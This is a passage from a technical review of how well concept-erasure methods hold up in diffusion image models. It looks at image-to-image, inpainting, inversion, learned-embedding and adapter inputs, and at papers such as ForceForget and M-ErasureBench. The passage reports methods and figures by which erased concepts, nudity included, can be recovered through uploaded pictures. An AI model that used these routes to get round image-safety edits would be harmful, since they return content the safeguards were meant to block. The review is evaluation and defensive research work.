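p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.40 and n = 800, the 95 percent confidence interval is 0.40 ± 0.034, or 36.6 to 43.4 percent. For the 92 percent in the first row, it is 90.1 to 93.9 percent.

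If the team published only the second row, the erasure would appear to block R2-D2 in 57 of every 100 uploads. Under a neutral prompt, it blocks 3 in 100. Treating the two sets of outputs as independent gives an interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.4, but a paired comparison would be better because the same pictures went through both models. The training probably had some effect, but a product that relied on it alone would return nearly every R2-D2 intact.

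The 92 percent does not show that the model retains the concept of R2-D2, since copying alone gives 96 percent. To test for it, the team would raise the strength. If the original model then restored the robot in 60 percent of outputs and the edited model in 58 percent, the edited model would very likely still have the concept. If the edited model restored it in only 10 percent, the training would have removed the concept or taught the model to avoid it.

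The interval assumes 800 separate pictures. Han and Li made five outputs from each of 800 explicit pictures, but outputs from the same picture tend to succeed or fail together, so the 4,000 results carry less information than results from 4,000 separate pictures would. Their safe condition has 500 outputs from a single picture, so it is weak evidence about other safe pictures. The formula also fails when the count is zero. If a detector finds nothing in 800 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/800, or 0.4 percent.

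### Looking inside the model

Developers who hold the weights can also examine the model's internal activity. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, use sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features. They train the autoencoders on the original model, using prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "cat" and "dog", and look for features that responded strongly to the concept before erasure and weakly afterwards. They then add a fixed pattern built from those features to the edited model's activations and check whether the concept returns in new scenes. As a control, they add a matched pattern built from random features.

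Of 78 pairings of an erasure method with a concept, 67 were suitable for the audit. The concept counted as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with the random pattern, which happened in 40 of the 67. That total uses the better of two rules for choosing where to intervene in each pairing; the rules alone gave 37 and 22. Recovery was common for objects and nudity (26 of 28 pairings) and less common for styles and copyrighted content (14 of 39).

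Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory, because earlier test results had influenced some of their choices. They then ran a new test on cats erased with UCE, with the procedure fixed in advance. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for the random pattern. The difference is real but smaller than their own 20-point margin. In a sample from the same pairing, human raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images, compared with 1 of 20 for the control. A pilot on a FLUX model gave 11 of 48 compared with 8 of 48, a difference that chance could easily produce.

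The copying objection applies here too, because the added pattern comes from the original model and carries information about the concept. It could even bring out the concept when the prompt didn't mention it. The random control shows that adding an arbitrary pattern is not enough, but it cannot show whether the edited model still encoded the concept of a cat or built one from the pattern the auditors supplied. The detector also counted some images as cats when they contained only cat fur. The audit is therefore best used alongside the crossed design, which tests the uploads themselves. The audit also needs the weights of both models, so outsiders cannot run it on a commercial editor.

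## Testing image-to-image generation

Image-to-image generation is the easiest picture input to test on an open model because it needs no extra network or further training. Meng, He and colleagues (2021) introduced the procedure in *SDEdit* to turn rough coloured strokes into realistic pictures. They showed that a diffusion model can start from any intermediate timestep, as long as the latent holds about as much noise as the model was trained on at that timestep.

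The program encodes the supplied picture into a latent and adds noise up to the timestep that the strength setting selects. It then denoises from that point as usual, under the user's prompt. Strength therefore also determines how many steps the model runs. A MindSpore Lab guide gives the example of a 50-step schedule at strength 0.8, which adds 40 steps of noise and then removes them. At strength 0.5, the model runs only the last 25 steps. It skips the early steps, which normally settle the layout, so an erasure that works mainly by changing the layout has little left to change.

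### The arithmetic at strength 0.5

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Common Diffusion Noise Schedules and Sample Steps are Flawed*, give the noise schedule of Stable Diffusion, which has 1,000 timesteps. The amount of noise added at timestep s is:

βₛ = (√0.00085 · (1 − i) + √0.012 · i)², where i = (s − 1) / 999

The quantity ᾱₜ in the noising formula is the product (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)…(1 − βₜ). Strength 0.5 corresponds to t = 500, and the calculation goes as follows:

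1. βₛ rises from 0.00085 at the first timestep to 0.0048 at the 500th, and the 500 values add up to 1.279.
2. The logarithm of ᾱ₅₀₀ is the sum of the 500 values of ln(1 − βₛ), which is −1.281.
3. ᾱ₅₀₀ is therefore e^(−1.281) = 0.278.
4. The weight of the picture is √0.278 = 0.527, and the weight of the noise is √(1 − 0.278) = 0.850.

The starting latent is then:

z₅₀₀ = 0.527 · z₀ + 0.850 · ε

The exact starting timestep depends slightly on the software. A common 50-step sampler uses only every twentieth timestep and would begin at 481, where the weights are 0.55 and 0.84. The same calculation gives the other rows below, except the last, which comes from Lin and colleagues.

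| Strength | Weight of the picture | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

### What survives at low and high strength

At strengths above about 0.36, the noise outweighs the picture. Yet McCormick (2022), in an illustrated tutorial, finds that at 0.5 "you can start to recognize the original image in the noise". This is because the noise differs from cell to cell of the latent, while a large shape covers many neighbouring cells. At 0.5, the noise has a weight of 0.85 and the picture 0.53. Averaging over a block of 8 × 8 cells in a 64 × 64 latent reduces the noise to about 0.11, but a shape that fills the block stays at 0.53. Pose, outline and broad areas of colour therefore survive, and the model has to redraw the fine detail.

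At strength 0.8, the same averaging leaves 0.12 of noise and 0.19 of picture, so only the largest shapes show through. Even strength 1.0 can leave a trace, because Stable Diffusion's noise schedule never quite destroys the picture, as Lin and colleagues point out. The trace includes the average level of each channel, which is roughly the picture's overall brightness and colour.

At low strength the output has to resemble the upload, whatever the model knows. Meng and colleagues proved a limit on how far the two can differ, for a version of diffusion that adds noise without shrinking the picture. With probability at least 1 − δ:

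‖x − x̂‖² ≤ σ² · (Cσ² + d + 2√(−d · ln δ) − 2 ln δ)

Here x is the upload, x̂ is the output, σ² is the variance of the added noise, d is the number of dimensions, and C is an upper limit on the squared size of the model's denoising estimate. As σ shrinks, the right-hand side goes to zero. If an erased model returns a forbidden picture at strength 0.1, that is almost no evidence about the erasure, because a model that had never seen the concept would probably return it too.

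Meng and colleagues found that strengths between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs, since more noise made the results more realistic but less faithful to the input. A strength of 0.5 is therefore a sensible choice for a test with only one setting.

### Six erasure methods on nude and clothed pictures

Han and Li used this setting in the ForceForget paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They produced 4,000 outputs from 800 nude starting pictures, which they had generated with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 500 outputs from a single clothed one. Every run used strength 0.5 and the same short prompt, which mentioned nudity.

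Besides ForceForget, they tested ESD, RECE, MACE and two methods that use pictures in training. The first, SafeGen, retrains the layers that process only the image. The second, Co-Erasing, was introduced in *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) and combines text prompts with pictures of the concept that the unedited model generated.

The table gives nudity removal rates in percent. Real users wrote the 200 ordinary prompts, which had led Stable Diffusion to make sexual images. Researchers constructed the 285 hostile prompts to bring nudity back.

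| Method | Ordinary prompts | Hostile prompts | Nude pictures | Clothed picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 78.0 | 0.0 | not reported | not reported |
| ESD | 89.5 | 63.5 | 12.4 | 87.2 |
| SafeGen | 83.3 | 81.8 | 18.8 | 59.2 |
| RECE | 96.0 | 95.4 | 28.6 | 60.6 |
| MACE | 99.5 | 73.1 | 8.4 | 91.0 |
| Co-Erasing | 100.0 | 73.3 | 9.75 | 93.8 |
| ForceForget | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 100.0 |

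The hostile prompts make the fairer comparison with the nude pictures because the unedited model produced nudity for every hostile prompt and would probably do so for most of the nude pictures. The five older methods removed between 63.5 and 95.4 percent of the nudity with hostile prompts, but between 8.4 and 28.6 percent with nude pictures. About 3,660 of 4,000 outputs still contained nudity with MACE, compared with about 144 with ForceForget.

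MACE may have had no effect on the nude pictures. Some of the 800 may show no body part that the detector counts, for example because of the pose, and those would be counted as "removed" whichever model was used. Running the detector on the starting pictures would have shown how many were like this.

When the input picture was clothed, any nudity in the output came from the model. SafeGen produced nudity in about 204 of 500 outputs and RECE in about 197, which for RECE is far worse than its result on hostile text. This is possibly because an erased model working from text alone can avoid nudity by not drawing a person, whereas here the latent already contains one. This failure is the more worrying one for a product, because the model turns a harmless photograph into a sexual one.

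The ranking of the older methods also nearly reverses between the two columns. RECE and SafeGen did best on nude pictures and worst on the clothed one, while MACE and Co-Erasing did the opposite. Five methods and one clothed picture are too few to establish a pattern, but a team would be unwise to infer one result from the other.

### How ForceForget trains

In each round of training, the model generates 32 images, and ForceForget scores each one for safety and for how well it matches a harmless description. Han and Li scale the two scores to the same range and add them to get the reward r.

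The update treats each denoising step as a decision and gives every step the reward of the finished picture:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ρₜ · ∇ log p(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ]

p(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, c) is the probability that the model moves from one latent to the next under prompt c. Training makes the steps that led to a highly rated picture more likely. The factor ρₜ corrects for the picture having been generated by a slightly older version of the model. It is the ratio of the step's probability under the current model to its probability under the older one. Han and Li limit the size of each update to keep this correction accurate. Training for nudity took about 12 GPU-hours.

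The adapter handles the last four of the 77 positions in Stable Diffusion's text embedding. The first 73 go through the usual key and value matrices, which training adjusts slightly, and the last four go through new matrices W′:

K = [c₁…c₇₃ · W_K ; c₇₄…c₇₇ · W′_K]

The values V follow the same pattern. Han and Li chose the end of the sequence because changing the first positions made the model worse at following harmless prompts.

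### Why it might transfer when the others do not

Part of the explanation may be that the test resembles the training. When the prompt asks for nudity, the model's half-finished latents initially show nude figures, much like a nude picture with noise added at strength 0.5. The starting pictures also came from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model that Han and Li fine-tuned. ESD's correction should weaken once the latent shows the concept, whereas ForceForget's reward is higher for a clothed result, however nude the latent was.

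The reward also gives the model something specific to draw instead. When training used only the description part of the reward, removal on sexual text prompts still reached 93.9 percent. A model that has learned to add clothes to a figure can keep the pose from the uploaded image, which seems easier than replacing the whole scene.

The adapter could also help. Its keys and values come from the text positions, but the queries come from the picture, so it could learn to make areas of bare skin attend heavily to those four positions.

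These explanations are guesses, since Han and Li tested the separate components only on text prompts. Those results were also erratic. Doubling the weight of the safety reward should have raised removal but lowered it from 98.0 to 82.0 percent, which suggests that results vary a good deal between training runs.

### How far the result can be trusted

The method's own developers measured the 96.4 percent, testing one concept at one strength, always with a prompt that names the concept. The adapter may behave differently under a neutral instruction such as "make it brighter". In CLIP's text encoder, the embedding at each position depends on the positions before it, so the padding after that instruction has different embeddings from the padding after a word for nudity.

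The missing result for the unedited model matters most for ForceForget's high score, because noise and a suitable prompt can remove a concept without any erasure. Das and colleagues showed this by using SDEdit on pictures of six celebrities, with a prompt for a random man or woman. A celebrity detector recognised at most 2 percent of the results, compared with at least 97 percent when they only rebuilt the pictures. Han and Li's prompt asked for nudity, so it probably did not raise ForceForget's score, but we cannot tell how much the noise did without testing the unedited model.

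The comparison also omits the strongest competing method on text prompts. DuMo, an erasure method from 2025, had a removal rate of 99.65 percent on the hostile prompts, but Han and Li excluded it and four others because their code did not fit the image-to-image software. They also do not report how much of the rest of each picture survived, so a model could score 100 percent by returning blurred or unrelated images. They acknowledge that ForceForget sometimes degrades harmless pictures. For artistic styles, they show sample image-to-image outputs but do not measure a removal rate.

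### What the reconstruction test adds

Han and Li cite Das and colleagues as earlier evidence that erasure for text prompts fails on pictures. That experiment relied on inversion, however, which makes copying easy. The inversion method comes from Huberman-Spiegelglas, Kulikov and Michaeli (2023), in *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space*, and their formula for the noise nₜ stored at each step shows why the model's errors cancel:

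nₜ = (zₜ₋₁ − μₜ(zₜ)) / σₜ

Here zₜ is a noisy version of the picture, μₜ(zₜ) is the model's prediction of the next latent and σₜ is the noise level. The program rebuilds the picture by computing μₜ(zₜ) + σₜ · nₜ, which equals zₜ₋₁ whatever the model predicted. Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues therefore report reconstruction "up to machine precision". Han and Li's test at strength 0.5 is better evidence of what an erased model can still draw.

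Das and colleagues repeated each run five times and confirmed the celebrity results with the detector, which recognised between 86 and 100 percent of the pictures rebuilt after erasure. They also used nude pictures to test SafeGen and a method based on preference training. The pixel errors were 12.20 and 12.21, compared with 12.19 without erasure.

In the main experiment, erased models oddly rebuilt some celebrities more accurately than the original model did. With a second inversion method, LEDITS++, the large gap disappeared for Brad Pitt, whose pixel error was 26.45 without erasure and 26.44 after MACE. This makes it more likely that the gap came from the baseline run.

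### A test on a newer editor

No independent group appears to have repeated Han and Li's experiment. In *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on a newer model, FLUX.1 Kontext, and included the unedited model. This editor starts from pure noise and receives the uploaded picture as extra tokens at every step, so it has no strength setting in the sense used above.

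The text-to-image model FLUX.1-dev first generated images from 854 sexual prompts from a standard set and 1,039 hostile ones. The first group produced 207 unsafe images and the second 449, which were then uploaded to Kontext. The table gives the number of outputs in which a detector found nudity. EraseAnything is an erasure method made for FLUX, and DES distorts the text embeddings of sexual prompts.

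| Method | 854 standard prompts | 1,039 hostile prompts | Edits of 207 pictures | Edits of 449 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 207 | 449 | 175 | 402 |
| ESD | 48 | 193 | 94 | 397 |
| UCE | 53 | 239 | 102 | 397 |
| EraseAnything | 86 | 265 | 97 | 400 |
| DES | 81 | 242 | 115 | 390 |

On the standard prompts, ESD cut the number of unsafe images by 77 percent. When the resulting pictures were used as uploads, it cut the number by 46 percent, so a good part of the protection carried over. On the larger set of uploads, ESD cut the number by 1 percent, and none of the four methods cut it by more than 3 percent. The pictures in the larger set came from hostile prompts and may be more explicit, which could explain the difference, though the paper does not test this.

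Yang, Li and colleagues also measured how much each input influences the partly generated picture, averaging over ten prompts. In text-to-image generation, the prompt had most of its influence in the first three steps. In editing, the uploaded picture dominated for most of the process and the text instruction mattered less. This would explain why a safeguard tied to words loses much of its effect in editing. Their own safeguard, UVR, searches the emerging picture for unsafe regions and weakens the upload's influence there. On the larger set of 449 uploads, it reduced the number of unsafe results from 402 to 151, about a third of the set.

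## Testing inpainting and half-finished images

Image-to-image generation adds noise to the whole upload, so the model may redraw any part of it. In inpainting, the user masks a region and the model fills in only that region. Forbidden content outside the mask therefore stays in the output even if the model has unlearned it, and only a guardrail can block it.

### Two ways to fill a hole

An ordinary diffusion model can inpaint without further training. Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, do this by blending. At each denoising step, the program takes the visible part from the original picture, with noise added to match that step, and takes the hole from the model:

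visible part = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε

hole = the model's next latent, computed from zₜ

zₜ₋₁ = m · (visible part) + (1 − m) · (hole)

The mask m is 1 where the picture is visible and 0 in the hole. The output reproduces the visible part exactly because ᾱ₀ = 1 at the last step, as noted in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026), a particle-physics paper that uses the method.

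The model in RePaint takes no text. It can still fill the hole sensibly because the denoiser receives the whole latent at once, and its estimate for each location depends on the others, partly through self-attention. For example, the model has learned that a dog's head is likely to be near its body, so it can fill in a head when the visible part shows the body.

Plain blending often fills the hole with something that doesn't fit the rest of the picture. In one of Lugmayr and colleagues' examples, it put fur in a gap in a picture of a dog, which matched the texture but made no sense there. The program adds the visible part at each step without taking account of what the model has drawn in the hole, and the later steps leave less and less room for correction. RePaint therefore puts some noise back and repeats the steps, though more than about ten repetitions bring little further benefit. A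 tester who doesn't run the original model as a control could mistake a poor fill caused by the procedure for successful erasure.

The alternative is to train a model for the task. In *GLIDE*, Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) describe doing this for an early OpenAI image generator. Blending gives the model only a noisy version of the surroundings, which sometimes left visible edges. They instead erased random regions of training pictures and gave the model the rest, along with the mask, through four extra input channels. Stable Diffusion's inpainting model has five extra channels, four for the encoded picture with the hole in it and one for the mask, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion Inpainting model card*. A model trained this way receives the surroundings without noise from the first step.

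The inpainting version of Stable Diffusion also learned to fill masked areas without a prompt, because its developers left out the text in 10 percent of cases during inpainting training. A user who leaves the prompt blank recreates that condition, which safety training on text prompts rarely covers.

### When the inpainting model is a separate checkpoint

Many erasure papers edit Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the inpainting checkpoint (a saved set of weights) doesn't inherit those edits because both versions were trained from version 1.2. The inpainting checkpoint's developers gave it 595,000 steps of ordinary training and then 440,000 steps of inpainting training. Stable Diffusion 2 also has a separate inpainting checkpoint, which Stability AI trained for 200,000 steps beyond the base model.

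If a product sends prompts to an erased model but masked photographs to an inpainting checkpoint that never received the safety training, tests on prompts don't measure how safely the product handles masked photographs. The inpainting checkpoint may also be unsafe with text alone, because the mask covered the whole image in a quarter of its training examples, so it learned to generate full pictures from prompts.

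The obvious fix is to erase the concept from both checkpoints. UCE's calculation should transfer easily, since it uses only the text matrices. Fine-tuning methods such as ESD are harder to adapt, because the developer must also choose which masked pictures to train on. Masking the whole picture would be simplest, but that would amount to ordinary text-to-image training, so the model would never train on a masked area whose surroundings suggest the forbidden content.

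### What developers said about inpainting in 2021 and 2022

OpenAI's researchers had already met a version of this problem with GLIDE. Before releasing a small version of the model, Nichol and colleagues removed pictures of people from its training data, along with several kinds of violent images and hate symbols. They then tried hostile prompts and found none that made the model produce a recognisable human. Yet they warned that it "retains inpainting capabilities" and that the potential for misuse needed more study. With inpainting, a user can upload a photograph of a person and alter the scene around them, even if the model cannot draw people.

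OpenAI's 2022 risk document for DALL·E 2, GLIDE's successor, discussed how people could use inpainting to add or remove objects or people and then threaten or harass others with the result, according to a summary by the AI website TOPBOTS. Google's *Imagen Editor and EditBench* (2022) raised a similar concern, giving the example of adding an illegal drug to a picture of a politician. It described easy, convincing misinformation of this kind as a risk of inpainting that text-to-image models did not have.

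OpenAI said its filters checked both prompts and uploaded images, and during the DALL-E preview it rejected uploads containing realistic faces. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) reports that the company lifted the ban that September, saying it had built new ways to detect and respond to misuse.

### Avoiding a concept or losing it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, which Lu and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses inpainting and half-finished images to investigate what erasure does to a model. Bayes' rule gives a compact way to state their distinction between avoidance and removal:

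P(x | c) ∝ P(x) · P(c | x)

P(x) is how likely the model is to produce image x without a prompt, and P(c | x) is how well that image fits the concept c. Avoidance interferes with guidance, which works through P(c | x), but leaves P(x) mostly unchanged, so the model can still draw the concept if something other than the text leads it there. Removal lowers P(x) for images of the concept, but the model may also lose the ability to draw similar things, because images of different concepts, such as churches and castles, can have a lot in common.

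Lu and colleagues erased ten objects, including churches, golf balls and garbage trucks, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They tested ESD-x, ESD-u, UCE, RECE, STEREO and two methods that train on pictures of the concept:

- Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the usual training loss, so the model gets worse at denoising pictures of the concept. Lu and colleagues used 500 pictures for each concept, which they generated with the original model.
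- Task Vector first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept better, also on 500 pictures, and then moves the original weights the opposite way: W = W₀ − 1.75 · (W′ − W₀), where W₀ is the original and W′ is the copy.

In the inpainting test, each model filled in a square cut from the centre of a picture of the concept. In the completion test, the original model ran the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the model with the concept erased finished the picture.

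The table gives the results from the paper's preprint. All columns except similarity show how often a classifier recognised the object, in percent. Similarity is the CLIP score between the filled square and the concept's name, multiplied by 100. The last column covers concepts that the researchers had not erased.

| Method | Plain prompt | Inpainting, whole image | Inpainting, similarity in the square | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Other concepts |
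|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | not reported | 77.7 | 29.5 | 78.0 | 78.0 | not reported |
| UCE | 4.4 | 69.1 | 26.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 69.1 | 26.8 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 68.2 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 68.5 | 23.9 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 63.8 | 22.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 66.8 | 25.9 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
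| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 61.7 | 24.8 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

### Why the inpainting accuracy looks worse than it is

The classifier recognised the erased object in at most 4.4 percent of images made with plain prompts, and in 61.7 to 69.1 percent after inpainting. The inpainting figures may overstate how badly erasure failed, because 81 percent of each image was still the original picture. The inpainted square measured 225 × 225 pixels in a 512 × 512 image.

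STEREO scored 63.8 percent, yet Lu and colleagues write that STEREO and gradient ascent "produce little to no meaningful inpainting". If those two models added almost nothing recognisable, the visible part of the image must account for a score of a little over 60 percent. The test's informative range is then about 62 percent to the original model's 77.7, and UCE and ESD-x, at 69.1, fall a little under halfway up it. This estimate is rough, because a badly wrong fill could also confuse the classifier and lower the score below what the visible part alone would earn. Running the classifier on pictures with a blank square would have shown how much the visible part contributes.

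The similarity scores avoid this problem because they cover only the square. All seven methods scored below the original model's 29.5, so erasure affected the fill. UCE and ESD-x scored closest to the original, and STEREO scored furthest from it. ESD-u had the second-lowest similarity but almost the same whole-image accuracy as UCE, which also suggests that the accuracy mostly reflects the visible part.

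These scores are noisy too, with standard deviations of 2 to 3.5 points, about as large as many of the gaps between methods. A square that merely continues a brick wall may also score fairly well for "church". Task Vector's score of 25.9 is easier to interpret because Lu and colleagues show an example of it restoring a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

It is also not entirely clear which weights the inpainting tests used. Lu and colleagues erased the concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but describe an inpainting pipeline based on version 1.5, and they don't explain how they combined the two. Results differed between erasure methods, which suggests that the edits took effect, but the pipeline may still have included parts of an unedited model.

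The size of the hole matters in much the same way as strength does in image-to-image generation. Filling a small hole in a golf ball requires little more than continuing the pattern. If the hole covers nearly the whole ball, the model has to generate most of the object itself. A tester could enlarge the hole until the original model begins to fail, then compare the erased model with the original at a size just below that.

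### Finishing a picture that another model began

The completion test is better evidence of what the erased models could still draw. After 10 of 50 steps, the latent has roughly as much noise as an upload at strength 0.8, and after 5 steps it has more, so the erased model has to draw most of the recognisable detail.

UCE did so in 62.1 percent of cases after 10 steps, compared with 4.4 percent when it started from noise. Its edit therefore works mainly by keeping the first few steps from moving towards the concept. RECE, which builds on UCE, reached 45.4 percent.

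STEREO had the best result on plain prompts, with no recognisable objects. When Lu and colleagues added extra noise during generation and kept the most concept-like of 24 images for each prompt, the object appeared in 1.1 percent of cases with STEREO, compared with 30.7 percent with ESD-x. But STEREO's resistance to altered text and extra noise was a poor guide to how it would handle a picture. When it received one after 10 steps, it completed the object in 21.2 percent of cases.

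Gradient ascent and Task Vector did best, at 3.2 and 6.1 percent. They are the only two methods that trained on noised pictures of the concept, which resemble what the models received in this test. Their training objectives would suggest this result, but the seven methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the training caused it.

Users of a product normally can't give it another model's half-finished picture, but image-to-image generation at high strength gives the model something very similar. The prompt may matter more. Lu and colleagues say they used the original prompt in the visual-context tests that recovered erased concepts. With a blank prompt, methods that act mainly on guidance would probably do worse, and gradient ascent might too, since it trained on pictures together with their prompts.

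### What removal costs

Lu and colleagues conclude that most current erasure methods lead models to avoid a concept without removing it. As they made the erasure stronger, models erased with gradient ascent or Task Vector tended to settle on one consistent replacement for the concept, while those erased with ESD produced varied pictures. They interpret a consistent replacement as a sign that the concept is gone and varied pictures as a sign that the model is only avoiding it, but caution that avoidance can sometimes produce consistent replacements too.

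The methods that came closest to removing a concept also did more damage to the model's ability to draw other things. Lu and colleagues had each erased model draw 10 images of each of the 12 concepts they had not erased from it. The classifier recognised the object in 75.0 percent of images from the UCE models but only 52.2 percent of those from the gradient ascent models. The results omit the original model's score on this test, but it was probably near the 78.0 percent in the completion columns. If so, gradient ascent reduced accuracy on harmless objects by about a third.

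A model that draws everything worse will also draw the erased concept worse, so general damage probably explains some of gradient ascent's success. It can't explain most of it, because accuracy on the erased concept fell from 78.0 to 3.2 percent in the completion test. General damage doesn't guarantee removal either, since STEREO lost about as much accuracy on other concepts as gradient ascent did but completed the erased object almost seven times as often. ESD-u made a different trade-off, keeping 70.4 percent accuracy on other concepts but completing the erased object in 36.9 percent of cases, which is far too often for a product with no other safeguard.

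## Testing reference images, inverted images and sketches

Inpainting leaves part of the upload unchanged in the output. With reference images, inversion and sketches, the program first converts the picture into a few feature vectors, a new word, a pattern of noise or an outline, and the model then draws the whole image from that. The content that reaches the output depends partly on how much of the picture the conversion keeps.

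### Image-prompt adapters

Ye and colleagues' IP-Adapter uses CLIP's image encoder to condense the reference picture into a single vector that reflects its content and style. A small trained network expands that vector into four tokens, and the adapter's own attention layers turn these into the keys and values K′ and V′. Four tokens cannot store a picture pixel by pixel, so if R2-D2 appears in the output, most of the robot's details must have come from the model.

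How much an erasure method can affect this route probably depends on which parts of the model it changes. UCE edits only the text matrices and AdvUnlearn only the text encoder, so with a blank prompt, a model treated with either method should respond to a reference picture almost as the original would. ESD-x also tunes the queries, which the adapter shares, so it may change how the model responds to the picture. Receler adds eraser modules after each cross-attention layer, where they may receive the combined output of text and picture, depending on how the developer connects them to the adapter.

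Direct measurements are scarce. In *Mind the Trojan Horse*, Chen, Dong and Xie (2025) used deliberately altered reference pictures and found that ESD-u reduced sexual output from a model with an adapter, but that this output rose again as the picture's weight increased. ESD-u would be expected to have some effect because it changes layers outside cross-attention, and every image passes through those layers. There appear to be no comparable tests of UCE, MACE, RECE, Receler or STEREO.

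Co-Erasing ought to do better than these methods because it trains with this kind of input. *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* describes how the method attaches an adapter-style image branch during erasure, applies the ESD objective conditioned on both the prompt and pictures of the concept, and then removes the branch. To support this approach, the paper reports that the nude images erased models still produced were closer in CLIP's embedding space to other nude images than to the word "nudity". That is weak support, because CLIP tends to place pictures closer to other pictures than to any text. In Han and Li's image-to-image test, Co-Erasing removed nudity from fewer than 10 percent of the outputs, so training with reference pictures did not help much with starting pictures. It is unclear whether it helps with reference pictures themselves. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) also uses text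 and images together for erasure, but it lists only prompt-based measures of erasure.

A team with an open model can measure this directly by running the original and edited models with the same adapter, reference pictures and seeds, first with a blank prompt and then with one that names the concept.

### Learned embeddings

A learned embedding turns pictures into text. Textual Inversion finds the new vector e by minimising the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, with the weights held fixed:

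e* = the e that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, [c, e])‖²

Here zₜ is the reference picture with noise added and [c, e] is the prompt with the new vector in place.

The vector that Textual Inversion fits to a user's pictures need not be close to the vector for the concept's name. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) describes fitting 50 such vectors to Van Gogh's style. Their cosine similarity to the vector for his name clustered around 0, roughly what two random vectors would give. A model trained to block the name, or close variants of it, may therefore never be trained on the vector that a user's pictures produce. However, these vectors were compared before the text encoder processes them, and their encoded forms could be more alike.

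### Running the sampler backwards

Inversion relies on a deterministic sampler called DDIM. At each step, DDIM uses the model's noise estimate ε̂ to guess the finished picture, then mixes that guess with the same noise at the next lower level:

guess = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

zₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · guess + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · ε̂

Sampling adds no fresh randomness, so the same prompt and starting latent always produce the same picture. To invert a picture, the program applies the same formula with t + 1 in place of t − 1, working from the clean latent up to something close to pure noise. The reversal is slightly inexact because the program uses the model's estimate at the current latent. An exact reversal would need the estimate at the noisier latent, which the program has not reached yet.

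DDIM inversion keeps only the final latent, whereas the method Das and colleagues used stores separate noise for every step. With DDIM inversion, the model therefore has to produce more of the image itself, although copying the input is still a concern when the same model does both the inversion and the generation.

### Measurements on ten everyday objects

The fullest comparison of these inputs is M-ErasureBench, which Weng and colleagues published in December 2025. They used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten harmless classes (airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model generated the 1,500 reference pictures for the learned embeddings and the inversions, 150 per class, from five short prompts with 30 random seeds each.

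The table gives reproduction rates in percent. The original model scored 96.1 percent on plain prompts.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Hostile prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, fitted on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Learned embedding, fitted on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Inverted latent, blank prompt, inverted by the erased model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
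| Inverted latent, blank prompt, inverted by the original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

The original model's 96.1 percent is also a useful ceiling for the inversion results, because the detector gave that score to the pictures later used as references, and perfect copies would score the same. The erased models came within about three points of it when they did their own inversion. They blocked almost none of the uploads, but this is little evidence of whether they could still draw a dog from scratch.

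The learned embeddings are better evidence that the models retain the erased knowledge. Each image starts from random noise, and the reference picture contributes a single vector of 768 numbers, compared with 16,384 in an inverted latent. A vector that small cannot hold enough information to make a model draw a dog if it has lost the ability. ESD and UCE models still drew the erased object in about 90 percent of cases, so most of the knowledge must have come from their own weights.

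### Why it matters which model does the fitting

Fitting an embedding on the erased model means searching for a vector that still works on that model. If the edit blocks the name "airplane" and its neighbours, the search continues until it finds a vector that the edit missed. An embedding fitted on the original model only has to produce an airplane on that model, so it may land in a region that the edit covers, and the fitting process would not correct this.

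However, the lower rates for these transferred embeddings rose when Weng and colleagues added slight random noise to the reference pictures before fitting. The rates went from 41.2 to 74.0 percent for ESD and from 35.7 to 54.2 percent for UCE, but Receler's rose only to 15.1 percent. The benchmark also does not report the original model's score with its own embeddings as a control, so some of the failures may come from poor embeddings rather than erasure.

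Weng and colleagues regard access to the erased model's weights as rarely realistic. That is fair for an outsider attacking a hosted service, but not for a service that offers personalisation. A company that fits embeddings to users' uploaded pictures of a subject will normally do so on its own safety-trained model. An editor that inverts uploaded photographs will likewise use the model it already runs. These products therefore recreate the conditions behind the higher figures, even though the user never sees the weights. A team assessing such a product should start from the 56 to 91 percent range for embeddings rather than the 12 to 41 percent range.

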